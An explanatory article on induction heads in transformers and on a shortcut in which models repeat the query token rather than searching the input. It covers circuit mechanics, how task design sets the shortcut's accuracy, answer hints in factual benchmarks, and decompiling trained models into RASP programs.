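# Copying the query token instead of searching for it: a shortcut in transformers trained on induction-style tasks

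## What is an induction-style task, and what should the model compute?

Query copying is a shortcut that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, can learn on tasks that require searching the input. In such a task, the model receives a sequence of tokens followed by a query token, and it has to find an earlier occurrence of the query token (the match) and answer with something it reads there. If the right answer in the training data is often the query token itself, the model can score well by repeating it without searching. Direct studies of this failure are scarce. Most of the evidence comes from similar cases, such as models that read the answer from a fixed position and language models that repeat a name from earlier in the text.

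In the standard version of the task, the right answer is the successor, the token immediately after the match. For example, if the sequence is C A F B D and the query token is A, the model receives C A F B D A. The match is the A at position 2, so the right answer is its successor, F.

Interest in this task goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), in which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyzed small language models with one and two layers. Only the two-layer models had components that complete a repeated pattern in this way, which they named induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains the name by analogy with inductive reasoning, since if F followed A once, F will probably follow A again. The heads still picked out the next token when Elhage and colleagues gave their model a sequence of random tokens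 repeated three times, so they do not rely on statistics about which words go together. More broadly, an induction-style task is any task whose answer depends on finding the match and reading something there.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model receives text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. In synthetic tasks, tokens are arbitrary symbols. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector learned for that token, and many models add a second vector for the token's position. Each position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. An early layer's output therefore stays available to later layers unless a later one cancels it. After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token,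 and the token with the highest score is the model's answer.

Most parts of a transformer work on one position at a time. Attention heads are the exception, since they move information between positions. From the residual stream vector at each position, a head computes three new vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, give the usual definition. For a model in which each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, it reads:

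$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{i,l}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

The score $s_{i,j}$ measures how well the query vector at position $i$ matches the key vector at position $j$, where $d$ is the dimension of both vectors. The middle expression, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and $c_i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Another matrix maps $c_i$ to the dimension of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

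Position 6 in the example can attend to six positions. If all six scores are equal, the softmax gives each position a weight of one sixth and the head returns a plain average. If one score is 5 and the others are 0, that position gets about 97 per cent of the weight, and the head in effect copies from it. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends, which the query and key vectors determine, can be separated from what information it moves, which the value vector and output matrix determine.

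The word "query" has two unrelated uses here. The query token is the final A in the input C A F B D A. A query vector is an internal quantity that every head computes at every position.

### The induction circuit, step by step

The standard solution uses two attention heads in different layers. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes this mechanism in detail.

The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At each position, it uses the position embeddings to attend to the position just before, regardless of which tokens are there. It then copies the previous token's identity into the current position's residual stream. At position 3, where the token is F, it records that the previous token was A. The head's matrices transform A's embedding during copying so that later layers can distinguish the previous token from the current one.

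| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | A | F | B | D | A |
| Record of the previous token | none | C | **A** | F | B | D |

The second-layer head is the induction head. At position 6, it forms its query vector from the token there, A. It forms the key vectors from the records in the bottom row of the table. Only position 3 has an A in that row, so only it gets a high attention score. Position 2 does not, although its token is A, because its record is C. The value vector at position 3 carries the identity of the token there, F. The head adds F to the residual stream at position 6, and the unembedding turns this into a high score for F.

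Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition because the first head's output goes into the second head's keys. This effectively shifts every key by one token, so when the second head searches for A, it attends to the token that followed A.

Trained models do not always use this minimal wiring. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found that a software bug had affected one of their diagrams. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. They also mention a second algorithm, based on arithmetic on positions, that is available to models that keep position embeddings in the residual stream. Partly for such reasons, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence, regardless of what feeds its keys. The head must attend to tokens that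 followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to.

Olsson and colleagues present evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context. They examined 34 transformers and switched off heads more than 50,000 times. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as correlational for large ones.

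### Why the circuit needs two layers

Before the first layer runs, the vector at position 3 encodes F and its position, and the vector at position 6 encodes A and its position. Neither vector contains anything about the other's neighbours. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the successor and the second A share no information at first, so a head has no way to connect them. A single head could match the A at position 6 with the A at position 2, but the value vector at position 2 carries A, so the head would return the query token instead of F.

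Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky prove a general version in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024). Their proof uses a sequence containing $k$ bits, each preceded by a 0 except for one, which is preceded by a question mark. The query token is also a question mark, so the right answer is the bit that follows the earlier question mark. In a one-layer model, each position adds a term to the weighted sum that depends only on its own token and position. Someone who knows the bits but not the place of the earlier question mark could therefore add up the terms from the bits and send the total to someone who knows only that place, who could then finish the calculation and read off the answer. Since the question mark might precede any of the bits, the message must be large enough to carry all $k$ of them. Its size is proportional to the number of heads times the embedding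 dimension times the bits of numerical precision, so this product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the length.

The theorem bounds the model's size, so it does not rule out a very wide one-layer model that solves the task on short inputs. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that bounds of this sort trade heads, dimension and precision against one another, and do not show that a given number of heads must fail at every dimension and precision.

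Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key already included information from the previous token, a change they call the "smeared key". The circuit could then form within a single layer, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models. This result also supports the diagnosis that a normal single layer lacks a record of the previous token.

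### How the circuit forms in training

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear abruptly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in their models; before then, the models predicted from token frequencies and gained nothing from a token's earlier occurrence. The timing varies with the data. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models of about a billion parameters and found that the circuit reached its final size at 20 to 23 billion tokens on one dataset and at about 6 billion on another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples that contribute most to induction heads are spread evenly over the whole run, so a sudden supply of such examples does not seem to cause the abrupt appearance.

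Muşat and colleagues give the most detailed account of the order of events. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on lists of item-label pairs followed by a query item, whose label the model had to give. In a simplified version of the model, three quantities mattered: how strongly the output layer reads what the second head retrieves, how strongly the second head matches the query item against the stored records, and how sharply the first head attends to the previous token.

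The readout emerges first, then the matching, and finally the previous-token attention. At the start all attention weights are equal, so the second head returns an average of everything in the context. This average contains the right label, diluted by the others, and reading it out already beats predicting nothing. Better matching helps only once the readout is in place. With $N$ pairs in the context, the readout takes time proportional to $N$ and the other two take time proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the context length makes the full circuit take about four times as long to appear.

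The proof of these rates assumes that all weights start at zero and that only the three quantities can change, though experiments in the simplified model agree with it. A more important limitation for query copying is that the account only describes how search develops when no other strategy helps. Items and labels are separate random vectors, so the query item is never the right label. The position embeddings are also random, so the model can't learn to read from a fixed position.

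### Variants of the task

Tasks differ in what the model has to read at the match and in which match counts when there are several. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) defines six retrieval tasks by combining two possible answers (the token to the right or left of the match) with three kinds of match (unique, first of several or last of several). In other tasks, the answer is the matched token itself or its location. The table gives the correct answers for query token A, first on the sequence used so far and then on one where A occurs twice.

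| The model reads | Unique match (C A F B D) | First match (C A F B A D) | Last match (C A F B A D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the successor | F | F | D |
| the predecessor | C | C | B |
| the matched token | A | A | A |
| the location | 2 | 2 | 5 |

For the predecessor, Veitsman and colleagues hypothesize an "anti-induction" circuit that mirrors the induction circuit. The previous-token head has already stored C at position 2, so a second head could attend to the match itself and copy the stored C instead of the token there. Pretrained language models do worse on the predecessor than on the successor. The matched token is a degenerate case because, if a match means an identical token, the answer is always the query token and the model doesn't need to search.

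Definitions also differ in how they treat repeated matches. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) notes that the original induction head uses every earlier occurrence, whereas Sanford and colleagues count only the most recent. Yang and colleagues build one transformer by hand for the most recent match and another for the most frequent successor. In a trained model, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found a circuit that combines all the matches into a distribution over what came next.

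If there is no match, Sanford and colleagues require a special "none" symbol as the output. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied instead attend to the first token and contribute nothing. Yang and colleagues have the transformer output the current symbol, so copying the query is correct by definition on those inputs.

When the right answer is the query token, a model that finds the match gives the same output as one that only repeats the query token. A correct output therefore does not show that the model searched for the match.

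## When does repeating the query token give the right answer?

How often the right answer and the query token coincide depends on how the designer of a task generates the examples. The agreement rate is the share of examples on which the right answer $y$ equals the query token $q$:

$$a = \Pr(y = q)$$

A model that only repeats the query token is right exactly when searching would give the same answer. The share of examples where this happens, called the agreement rate, is therefore the accuracy of query copying. Computing it doesn't require training a model. On the remaining examples, called separating inputs, searching and query copying give different answers.

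### Three worked examples

The following three designs are worked examples, not published experiments.

In design A, the label is the matched token, which is always the same as the query token. The agreement rate is 100 per cent, so the task never tests search, however long or varied the sequences are. A model with no attention heads could solve it, because the query token is already at the final position. An off-by-one error in the code that builds the labels can turn the standard task into design A.

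In design B, the label is the successor of the first match, and the sequences contain runs. Each token repeats its predecessor with probability 0.6 and otherwise comes from a uniform draw over 10 tokens. The designer fixes the query token first, then generates sequences and keeps those in which it occurs before the end. The token after the first match is the query token again if the run continues, or if a fresh draw happens to land on it:

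$$a = 0.6 + \frac{0.4}{10} = 0.64$$

Query copying therefore scores 64 per cent. Discarding the other sequences doesn't change this figure, because the decision to keep a sequence depends only on the tokens up to the first match. The rate rises above 64 per cent if the designer instead generates the sequence first and then takes the query token from a random position in it, because this picks tokens with long runs more often.

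If the label is the successor of the last match and the sequence doesn't end in the query token, query copying scores 0. The successor can't be the query token, because it would then be a later match itself. For example, in the sequence D D A A A F F C with query token A, the token after the first match is A and the token after the last match is F. The same argument gives an agreement rate of 0 for the tasks with a unique match that Veitsman and colleagues defined. The reverse holds for the predecessor, since the token before the last match can be the query token but the token before the first match can't.

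In design C, the label is the query token's position in the list. The list contains the values 0 to 7 in positions numbered 0 to 7, and the values are in order except for one random swap. In the list 0 1 6 3 4 5 2 7, for example, the right answer is 3 for query token 3 and 2 for query token 6. The swap moves two of the eight values, so with a random query the agreement rate is 6/8, or 75 per cent. The rate rises with the length of the list, to 62/64 or about 97 per cent for 64 values. If the designer shuffles the list completely, one value on average stays in its own place, and the rate for eight values drops to 1/8.

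Design C has a high agreement rate only because values and locations share the same names. If the locations were the letters a to h, the rate would be 0. The model could still learn a fixed table (0 gives a, 1 gives b and so on) and score 75 per cent without looking at the list. It is therefore useful to calculate a second quantity, the best accuracy that any rule can reach from the query token alone:

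$$b = \sum_q \Pr(q)\, \max_y \Pr(y \mid q)$$

The agreement rate $a$ is never higher than $b$. If $a$ is low, query copying can't score high, but other rules that ignore the sequence still could unless $b$ is low too.

| Design | Agreement rate $a$ | Best accuracy from the query token alone $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| A: matched token | 100% | 100% |
| B: successor of the first match | 64% | 64% |
| B: successor of the last match | 0% | 11% |
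| C: location, one swap | 75% | 75% |
| C: the same, with letters for locations | 0% | 75% |

The 11 per cent in the third row comes from guessing among the nine tokens other than the query token. Whether a model trained on design B or C stops at the shortcut or goes on to learn search depends on what the loss rewards.

### Agreement in published recall tasks

Researchers often test search with associative recall, in which the model must return the value paired with a given key, as in the item-label task of Muşat and colleagues. In the version that *DART* (2026) uses, keys and values come from disjoint vocabularies, so repeating the query token is never right. The pairings also change from one example to the next, so a fixed table from keys to values does no better than chance.

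*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) instead draws the values uniformly from the same alphabet of $V$ symbols as the keys. A key and its value are then the same by chance in $1/V$ of cases, or 1 per cent for 100 symbols. A shared vocabulary also prevents the model from relying on preassigned roles, because the same token can be a key in one example and a value in another, as *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) points out. With disjoint vocabularies, a token's identity shows whether it could be the answer. A designer can avoid both problems by using one vocabulary and rejecting pairs in which key and value are equal.

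Papers less often measure a shortcut's accuracy on the data. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) does this for the shortcut of copying the token a fixed number of places back. The task repeats a stretch of tokens within a sequence of 128, and the stretch's length and offset vary between sequences. The best fixed distance scores 6.5 per cent, which is far from solving the task but about eight times the 0.78 per cent expected from uniform guessing over 128 tokens. If the distance between repeats were constant, the shortcut would solve the task, and a head that seemed to find matches might only be copying from a fixed distance.

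When the query token comes last in the input, repeating it is the same as predicting the next token by copying from one place back. Query copying is then a special case of copying from a fixed distance back, so a test of all fixed distances includes it if the distances start at one.

### Factual questions that contain their answers

A similar fault appears in datasets of real facts, where a model can sometimes answer correctly by copying from the subject. The benchmark LAMA tests what language models know by having them fill in a missing word, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". Like the query token, the subject, Fiat Multipla, identifies what to look up. Unlike in induction-style tasks, the model should recall the fact from its training, not find it earlier in the input. The answer, "Fiat", is also only part of the subject, so the model has to copy the right part.

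Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found that the right answer was a substring of the subject in 12 per cent of the LAMA questions they used. The share varied greatly by type of question, reaching 81 per cent for manufacturers and 75 per cent for questions about what something is named after. When they removed these questions, the score of the language model BERT fell from 29.2 to 22.3 per cent. (The score is the share of questions on which the model's first guess is right, averaged over the types of question.)

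Most of BERT's drop in score seems to come from the missing overlap between subject and answer. If the remaining questions were just harder, a second model would probably have done worse on them too. This model was BERT with each subject's name replaced by a single vector for the person or thing, so it could not read the name. It scored 29.1 per cent on the full set of questions and 29.2 per cent on the remaining ones.

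Questions can still contain hints after the overlap is removed. BERT often guessed a person's native language from the sound of their name, which works for Jean Marais (French) but not for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. After Poerner and colleagues also deleted questions with revealing personal names, BERT's score fell to 20.2 per cent. As with the fixed table in design C, the query alone makes the answer easy to guess, even though it doesn't contain the answer. Later benchmarks adopted the simpler filter, which removes overlap. *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (2021), for instance, discards pairs such as "iron deficiency" and "iron".

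### The hinted and no-hint prompts

The same fault appears in a dataset for studying how models choose between memory and context. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) took facts from CounterFact, which pairs true statements with false alternatives, and placed the false version first. One of their prompts is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model answers Google if it copies from the earlier sentence and Apple if it recalls the fact. They prepared 10,000 prompts each for GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and Pythia (6.9 billion).

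GPT-2 scored the false answer above the true one in 96 per cent of cases, even though two of its attention heads lowered the false word's score. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word, the true answer scored higher in about half of all prompts. This could look like a switch from copying to recall.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, noticed that the subject contains the true answer as a substring in 6,229 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts. They separated these hinted prompts from the other 3,771 and repeated the intervention on both sets, multiplying the attention by 10. GPT-2 gave the true answer in about 53 per cent of cases overall, but the rate was 71 per cent with a hint and only 23 per cent without one. In 45 per cent of the no-hint cases, the intervention removed the false answer but GPT-2 didn't give the true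 one either.

A further test by Campregher and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the false word in the prompt with the true one, so that repeating it was correct. The same intervention then lowered GPT-2's share of true answers to below 70 per cent. The heads evidently suppress repetition from the context whether or not the repeated word is true. The intervention only strengthened attention to the word in the first sentence, so the model could still copy a company's name from inside the subject.

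For Pythia, 2,855 prompts contained a hint and 7,145 did not. The gap between the two sets was much smaller, and in the no-hint set the intervention raised the share of true answers from about 30 to about 40 per cent. The larger model seems to recall more of the facts.

The two sets also differ in subject matter, which weakens the comparison. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, sorted the GPT-2 prompts by topic and found that more than half were about vehicles or about computers and electronics. Almost all of these are about which company makes a product, and most of the product names begin with the company's name, as in "Nintendo DS Lite" and "Microsoft Office 2007". Prompts about arts and entertainment are more often about a celebrity's citizenship, which the name does not contain. The intervention made the true answer dominant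 only for vehicles, computers and electronics, and internet and telecom. This is consistent with copying from the subject, but the important heads also differ somewhat between topics, so the hint can't be assumed to explain the whole gap of 48 percentage points. Changing only the subject of each prompt would separate the two explanations.

It is also unclear why so many GPT-2 prompts had a hint. Campregher and colleagues suspect the selection procedure is the reason. Ortu and colleagues reported keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, and a small model may do this most easily when the answer is in the subject. Pythia's lower share of hinted prompts fits this idea. However, Dotsinski and colleagues found that the true answer was GPT-2's top prediction on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia. Almost half of the GPT-2 prompts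 should therefore have failed the filter, so the selection procedure is a weak explanation for the high share of hints.

The 62.3 per cent figure should not be generalised to all of CounterFact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 CounterFact statements that a larger model, GPT-2 XL, completes correctly, and found none in which the subject and answer overlap. For 510 of them, the model may have relied on other cues, mainly the wording of the prompt or the sound of a person's name.

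### A task where copying the last name is always wrong

Indirect object identification is a task in which repetition gives the wrong answer by design. In a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be Mary, the name that occurs only once. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduced this task to sequences of six tokens: a start marker, two different names, a repetition of one of them, a middle marker, and the answer. With six names, there are 60 possible sequences.

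The last name before the middle marker acts as the query token, since it tells the model which name occurs twice. The answer is always the other name, so the agreement rate is 0. Other simple rules do better, but none of the ones below gets past one half:

| Rule | John Mary Mary → John | John Mary John → Mary | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeat the last name | Mary | John | 0% |
| read the first name | John | John | 50% |
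| read the second name | Mary | Mary | 50% |
| give the successor of the match | Mary | Mary | 50% |

The last row shows that this isn't a standard induction task. In the first template, the matching token is the Mary in second place, and the next token is Mary again, so a model that finds the match and reads the next token still gives the wrong answer.

Adhikari trained small attention-only transformers. A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent. With two heads in the same layer, it reached 100 per cent. One head attended about equally to the first two names and raised the scores of both. The other put about half of its attention on the last name, and its output pointed mostly along the difference between the right name and the wrong one. Added together, the two outputs reinforced the right name and largely cancelled the wrong one.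 Adhikari notes that the heads' roles overlap, because the second head also contributes somewhat to the sum of the two names.

The result is close to what you get by adding the first two names and subtracting the last. For John, Mary, Mary this leaves John, and for John, Mary, John it leaves Mary. A single head would struggle to do this because its attention weights are all positive and every name passes through the same matrices, so it can't add a name at one position and subtract it at another. The calculation doesn't require the model to find where the repeated name first occurred. An agreement rate of 0 therefore means that copying the query token never gives the right answer, but it doesn't by itself force the model to search.

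Position information helped, since the same two-head model reached only about 70 per cent without position embeddings. But every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the perfect score does not show whether the model can handle new names or longer inputs.

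## How does the query token reach the output inside the model?

A transformer can copy the query token to its output directly through the residual stream, through an attention head that attends to the final position itself, or through a head that attends to the match. Elhage and colleagues separate such routes by multiplying out the matrices of a model with one layer of attention. Let $x_j$ be a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place that stands for the token at position $j$. Leaving out position embeddings, the model's scores for the next token at the final position $n$ are:

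$$\text{scores} = W_U W_E\, x_n + \sum_h \sum_{j \le n} \alpha^h_{n,j}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, x_j$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $W_{OV}^h$ is the product of head $h$'s output and value matrices, and $\alpha^h_{n,j}$ are the head's attention weights. Each product that starts with $W_U$ and ends with $W_E$ is a square table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is how much reading token $c$ raises the score of token $r$. The diagonal entries are how much each token raises its own score, so copying requires them to be large.

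### The direct path

The term $W_U W_E\, x_n$ involves no attention. The embedding adds the query token's vector to the residual stream at the final position, and the unembedding maps it to logits. The model repeats the query token if that token's diagonal entry in $W_U W_E$ is the largest in its column and the other terms in the logits don't outweigh it.

This may take very little learning. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so each entry in the table is the dot product of two token vectors. Suppose there are 150 tokens with random vectors of length 1 in 64 dimensions. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, while its dot product with another vector averages about 0.1 in absolute value. The direct path therefore favours the query token before any training, though by a small margin.

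In language models, the direct path mostly helps predict which token comes next rather than copying the current one. Elhage and colleagues point out that it can only affect bigram statistics, meaning how likely one token is to follow another. It seems to store pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Most transformers also contain MLPs, small networks that process each position separately. An MLP can turn the query token into an answer without using the rest of the sequence, so a model can copy without attention even if $W_U W_E$ has no strong diagonal.

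### A head that attends to its own position

A head can also read the query token at the final position $n$ and write it back there. If the head gives all its attention to position $n$, its term reduces to $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, x_n$, which is the direct path with one more matrix in the middle. The head has to score position $n$ highest, which it can learn from position embeddings alone, and $W_{OV}^h$ has to preserve the token's identity.

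A head that attends to the query token may lower that token's score, so attention alone does not show copying. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to the current token and write roughly the negative of what they read, possibly to clear space in the residual stream. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes a similar head in GPT2-Medium. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, it attends to the second mention of the repeated name, which acts as the query token, and lowers that name's score. It contributed more than any other head to the model's preference for the right name.

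### A head that attends to the match

In the input C A F B D A, a head at position 6 can attend to the A at position 2 and copy the token there. To find it, the head compares tokens through the table $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$, where $W_{QK}^h$ combines its query and key matrices. A large diagonal in this table gives identical tokens a high attention score. Since the token at the match is by definition the query token, the head's term becomes:

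$$\sum_{j:\, x_j = x_n} \alpha^h_{n,j}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, x_j = \Big(\sum_{j:\, x_j = x_n} \alpha^h_{n,j}\Big)\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, x_n$$

Only the total attention to copies of the query token matters, not how the head divides it among them, because attending to any copy returns the token already at the final position. A head that compares tokens and ignores position can't distinguish the A at position 2 from the A at position 6, so it gives them equal weight.

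In an attention map, which displays the weights $\alpha$, this looks like search because the head attends from the query token to the match wherever the match is. An induction head's map looks almost the same, except that the head attends to the token after the match. For example, when a sequence of 100 random tokens repeats, the match is 100 positions back and the token after it is 99 back.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used such sequences to measure both patterns in GPT-2 small. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 (the first number gives the layer, counted from 0) were among the three strongest duplicate-token heads, which attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. Head 0.10 did not stand out on random tokens, but in ordinary text it attended strongly to the current token and, when that token was a repeated name, also to its earlier occurrence. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*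 (2023) also found head 0.1 when studying how the model continues sequences of numbers and similar items, where the head probably responded to repetition in general.

The two patterns differ by one position when a head copies single tokens. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), some heads instead copy whole words that span several tokens, and these heads attend to the last token of the upcoming word. A head can therefore attend several positions beyond the match and still be part of a search.

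Duplicate-token heads can also help the model find an answer other than the query token. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT2-Medium prompts that list, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. At the second "pencil", a duplicate-token head attends to the first one and an induction head attends to the token after it. Other heads pass this information to the end of the prompt, where later heads use it to choose a colour. When they stopped the final position from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about what guessing among three colours would give. In the sentences about two names, later heads use the same kind of signal to determine which name to avoid.

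Researchers can test whether an attention head copies a token by changing what the head reads but not where it attends. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) does this for heads that raise the score of a repeated name, replacing the value vector at the name's first mention with one from a prompt that has a different name there. The head's effect should follow the new name if it copies, and stay the same if it only detects that some name repeats. The results pointed to copying, although the paper's main causal evidence comes from other interventions.

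### What the two-layer circuit needs in addition

The table compares what a model has to learn for each route, with C A F B D A as the input. Superscripts 1 and 2 stand for the first-layer and second-layer heads of the induction circuit.

| Route | Position attended to from position 6 | Tables that need a large diagonal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct path | none | $W_U W_E$ | A |
| head attending to itself | 6 | $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | A |
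| duplicate-token head | 2 | $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | A |
| induction circuit | 3 | $W_E^\top W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1} W_E$ and $W_U W_{OV}^{2} W_E$ | F |

The duplicate-token head and the induction head both have to match identical tokens and copy what they read. But the induction head reads the record of the previous token through $W_{OV}^{1}$, which only works if a first-layer head has learned to attend one position back. The induction circuit therefore needs two coordinated heads, while the direct path needs a single table.

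### Rewriting a trained model as a program

With a small enough model, it is possible to extract the whole computation. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate trained transformers into short programs. RASP is a small programming language for operations on sequences, and their version of it has four operations:

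- `select` scores pairs of positions, as query and key vectors do.
- `aggregate` uses these scores to take a weighted average across positions, as a head does.
- `element_wise_op` transforms each position separately, as an MLP does.
- `project` turns the result into scores for the next token.

Programs start with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token and the position number at each place in the sequence.

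The first step rewrites the model as a program without simplifying it. Every path through the heads gets its own variable, much like the terms in the sum at the start of this section. The translation is exact if a fixed linear map can replace layer normalization, which rescales each vector according to its own spread. The programs can be extremely long. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a model with one layer and four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and one with four layers and four heads per layer becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

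The second step removes everything that has no causal effect on the output. Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. They train the gates to keep as few connections as possible while staying close to the original model's output probabilities. They prune in stages, starting with coarse connections, so they never have to write out the full program. They then try to replace the remaining learned matrices with simple ones from a library, such as "key equals query". Pruning reduces both programs for the most frequent character to three lines.

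A program counts as faithful if it gives the same answer as the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs. If the answer has several tokens, all of them must match. Huang and colleagues choose the shortest faithful program. Because the test compares the program's answers with the model's rather than with the correct ones, a faithful program should reproduce any shortcut the model uses.

### The program for copying a string

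In one of the tasks, the model copies a string in which every token is unique. Given 14 23 6 9 and a separator, it must write 14 23 6 9 and then an end marker. Each token it writes acts as the query token for the next one. After writing 14, for example, the model has to find the 14 in the input and output the token after it, 23. Huang and colleagues extracted the following program (notation slightly simplified) from a two-layer model with one head per layer.

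| Line | Program | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, k==q-1)` | selects the previous position |
| 2 | `a1 = aggregate(s1, token)` | stores the previous token at each position |
| 3 | `s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, k==q)` | finds the position whose stored token equals the current token |
| 4 | `a2 = aggregate(s2, token)` | reads the token at that position |
| 5 | `logits1 = project(a2, out==inp)` | raises that token's score |
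| 6 | `logits2 = project(bias)` | favours the end marker if no other token scores highly |
| 7 | `prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)` | turns the scores into probabilities |

This is the induction circuit. An extra rule for the separator makes the program begin with the first token of the string.

The program copies correctly on 100 per cent of test inputs, after rounding, and matches the model on 94 per cent. The model was right on at least 99 per cent of inputs in every length range, so it and the program should agree on at least 98 per cent, unless Huang and colleagues measured the scores under different conditions.

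A program for query copying needs only one line before the softmax:

| Line | Program | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `logits1 = project(token, out==inp)` | raises the current token's score |
| 2 | `prediction = softmax(logits1)` | turns the scores into probabilities |

This second program is an illustration, not a result of the study. Nothing in the training data would have led the model to learn it, because the agreement rate is 0 when every token is unique.

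Changing `k=a1` to `k=token` in line 3 of the longer program also turns it into query copying. Line 3 then selects positions that hold the current token, as a duplicate-token head does, and line 4 reads that same token again.

A head that attends to the match can still find the right answer if it reads something other than the matched token. When the model has to copy a string in reverse, the right answer is the token before the match. For this task, Huang and colleagues extracted a program with an "anti-induction" operation, which selects the position with the same token but reads the previous token stored there. The current position also matches itself, but in this program every position after the separator stores the separator in place of its previous token, so these positions don't interfere.

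The output therefore depends on both what the head compares with the query token and what it reads at the selected position:

| Compared with the query token | Read at the selected position | Output |
|---|---|---|
| stored previous token | token | successor |
| token | stored previous token | predecessor |
| token | position | location of the match |
| token | token | query token |

An attention map can look the same for the last three rows, because it shows only where a head attends.

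### When the direct path is the right algorithm

In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 12 and 16, and has to write 12 13 14 15 16 and an end marker. The program produces most of its output with a line that applies `project` to `token`, using a matrix that maps 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on. The matrix has its large values one step off the diagonal, so the program outputs the next number instead of repeating the current one. It doesn't need to search the input for that number, because 14 always follows 13. The program uses attention only to start and end the sequence. At the separator, attention retrieves the starting number. Later, it checks whether the input contains a number larger than the current one, and if not, the program outputs the end marker.

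Some tasks need no attention. Huang and colleagues also trained models on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, to list every token that may come next. In one language, each string is a run of a's, followed by runs of b's, c's, d's and e's. After an a, the next token can be another a or a b. The extracted program is a single `project` from the current token, and its accuracy and match with the model were both 100 per cent. Repeating the current token is one of the right answers in this language. For strings that consist only of 1s, the program doesn't read the input, since another 1 or the end of the string is always allowed.

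A strong direct path is therefore a fault only if the right answer depends on the rest of the sequence.

### Which models the method could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. For eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one model worked on the longer inputs, and the method extracted a program for all eight. The other three tasks were binary addition, parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even or odd) and copying strings of two randomly repeating symbols. No model generalised to longer inputs on these tasks, and the method extracted no programs for them. These results support a proposed link between short programs and success on longer inputs.

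The split also appears between models trained on the same task. The two-layer model and a larger one with four layers and four heads per layer both copied unique tokens perfectly up to length 50. On inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, the two-layer model scored about 99 per cent and the larger one scored 0. The method extracted a program only from the two-layer model. When Huang and colleagues trained the two-layer design ten times from different random starting points, seven models generalised and seven yielded programs.

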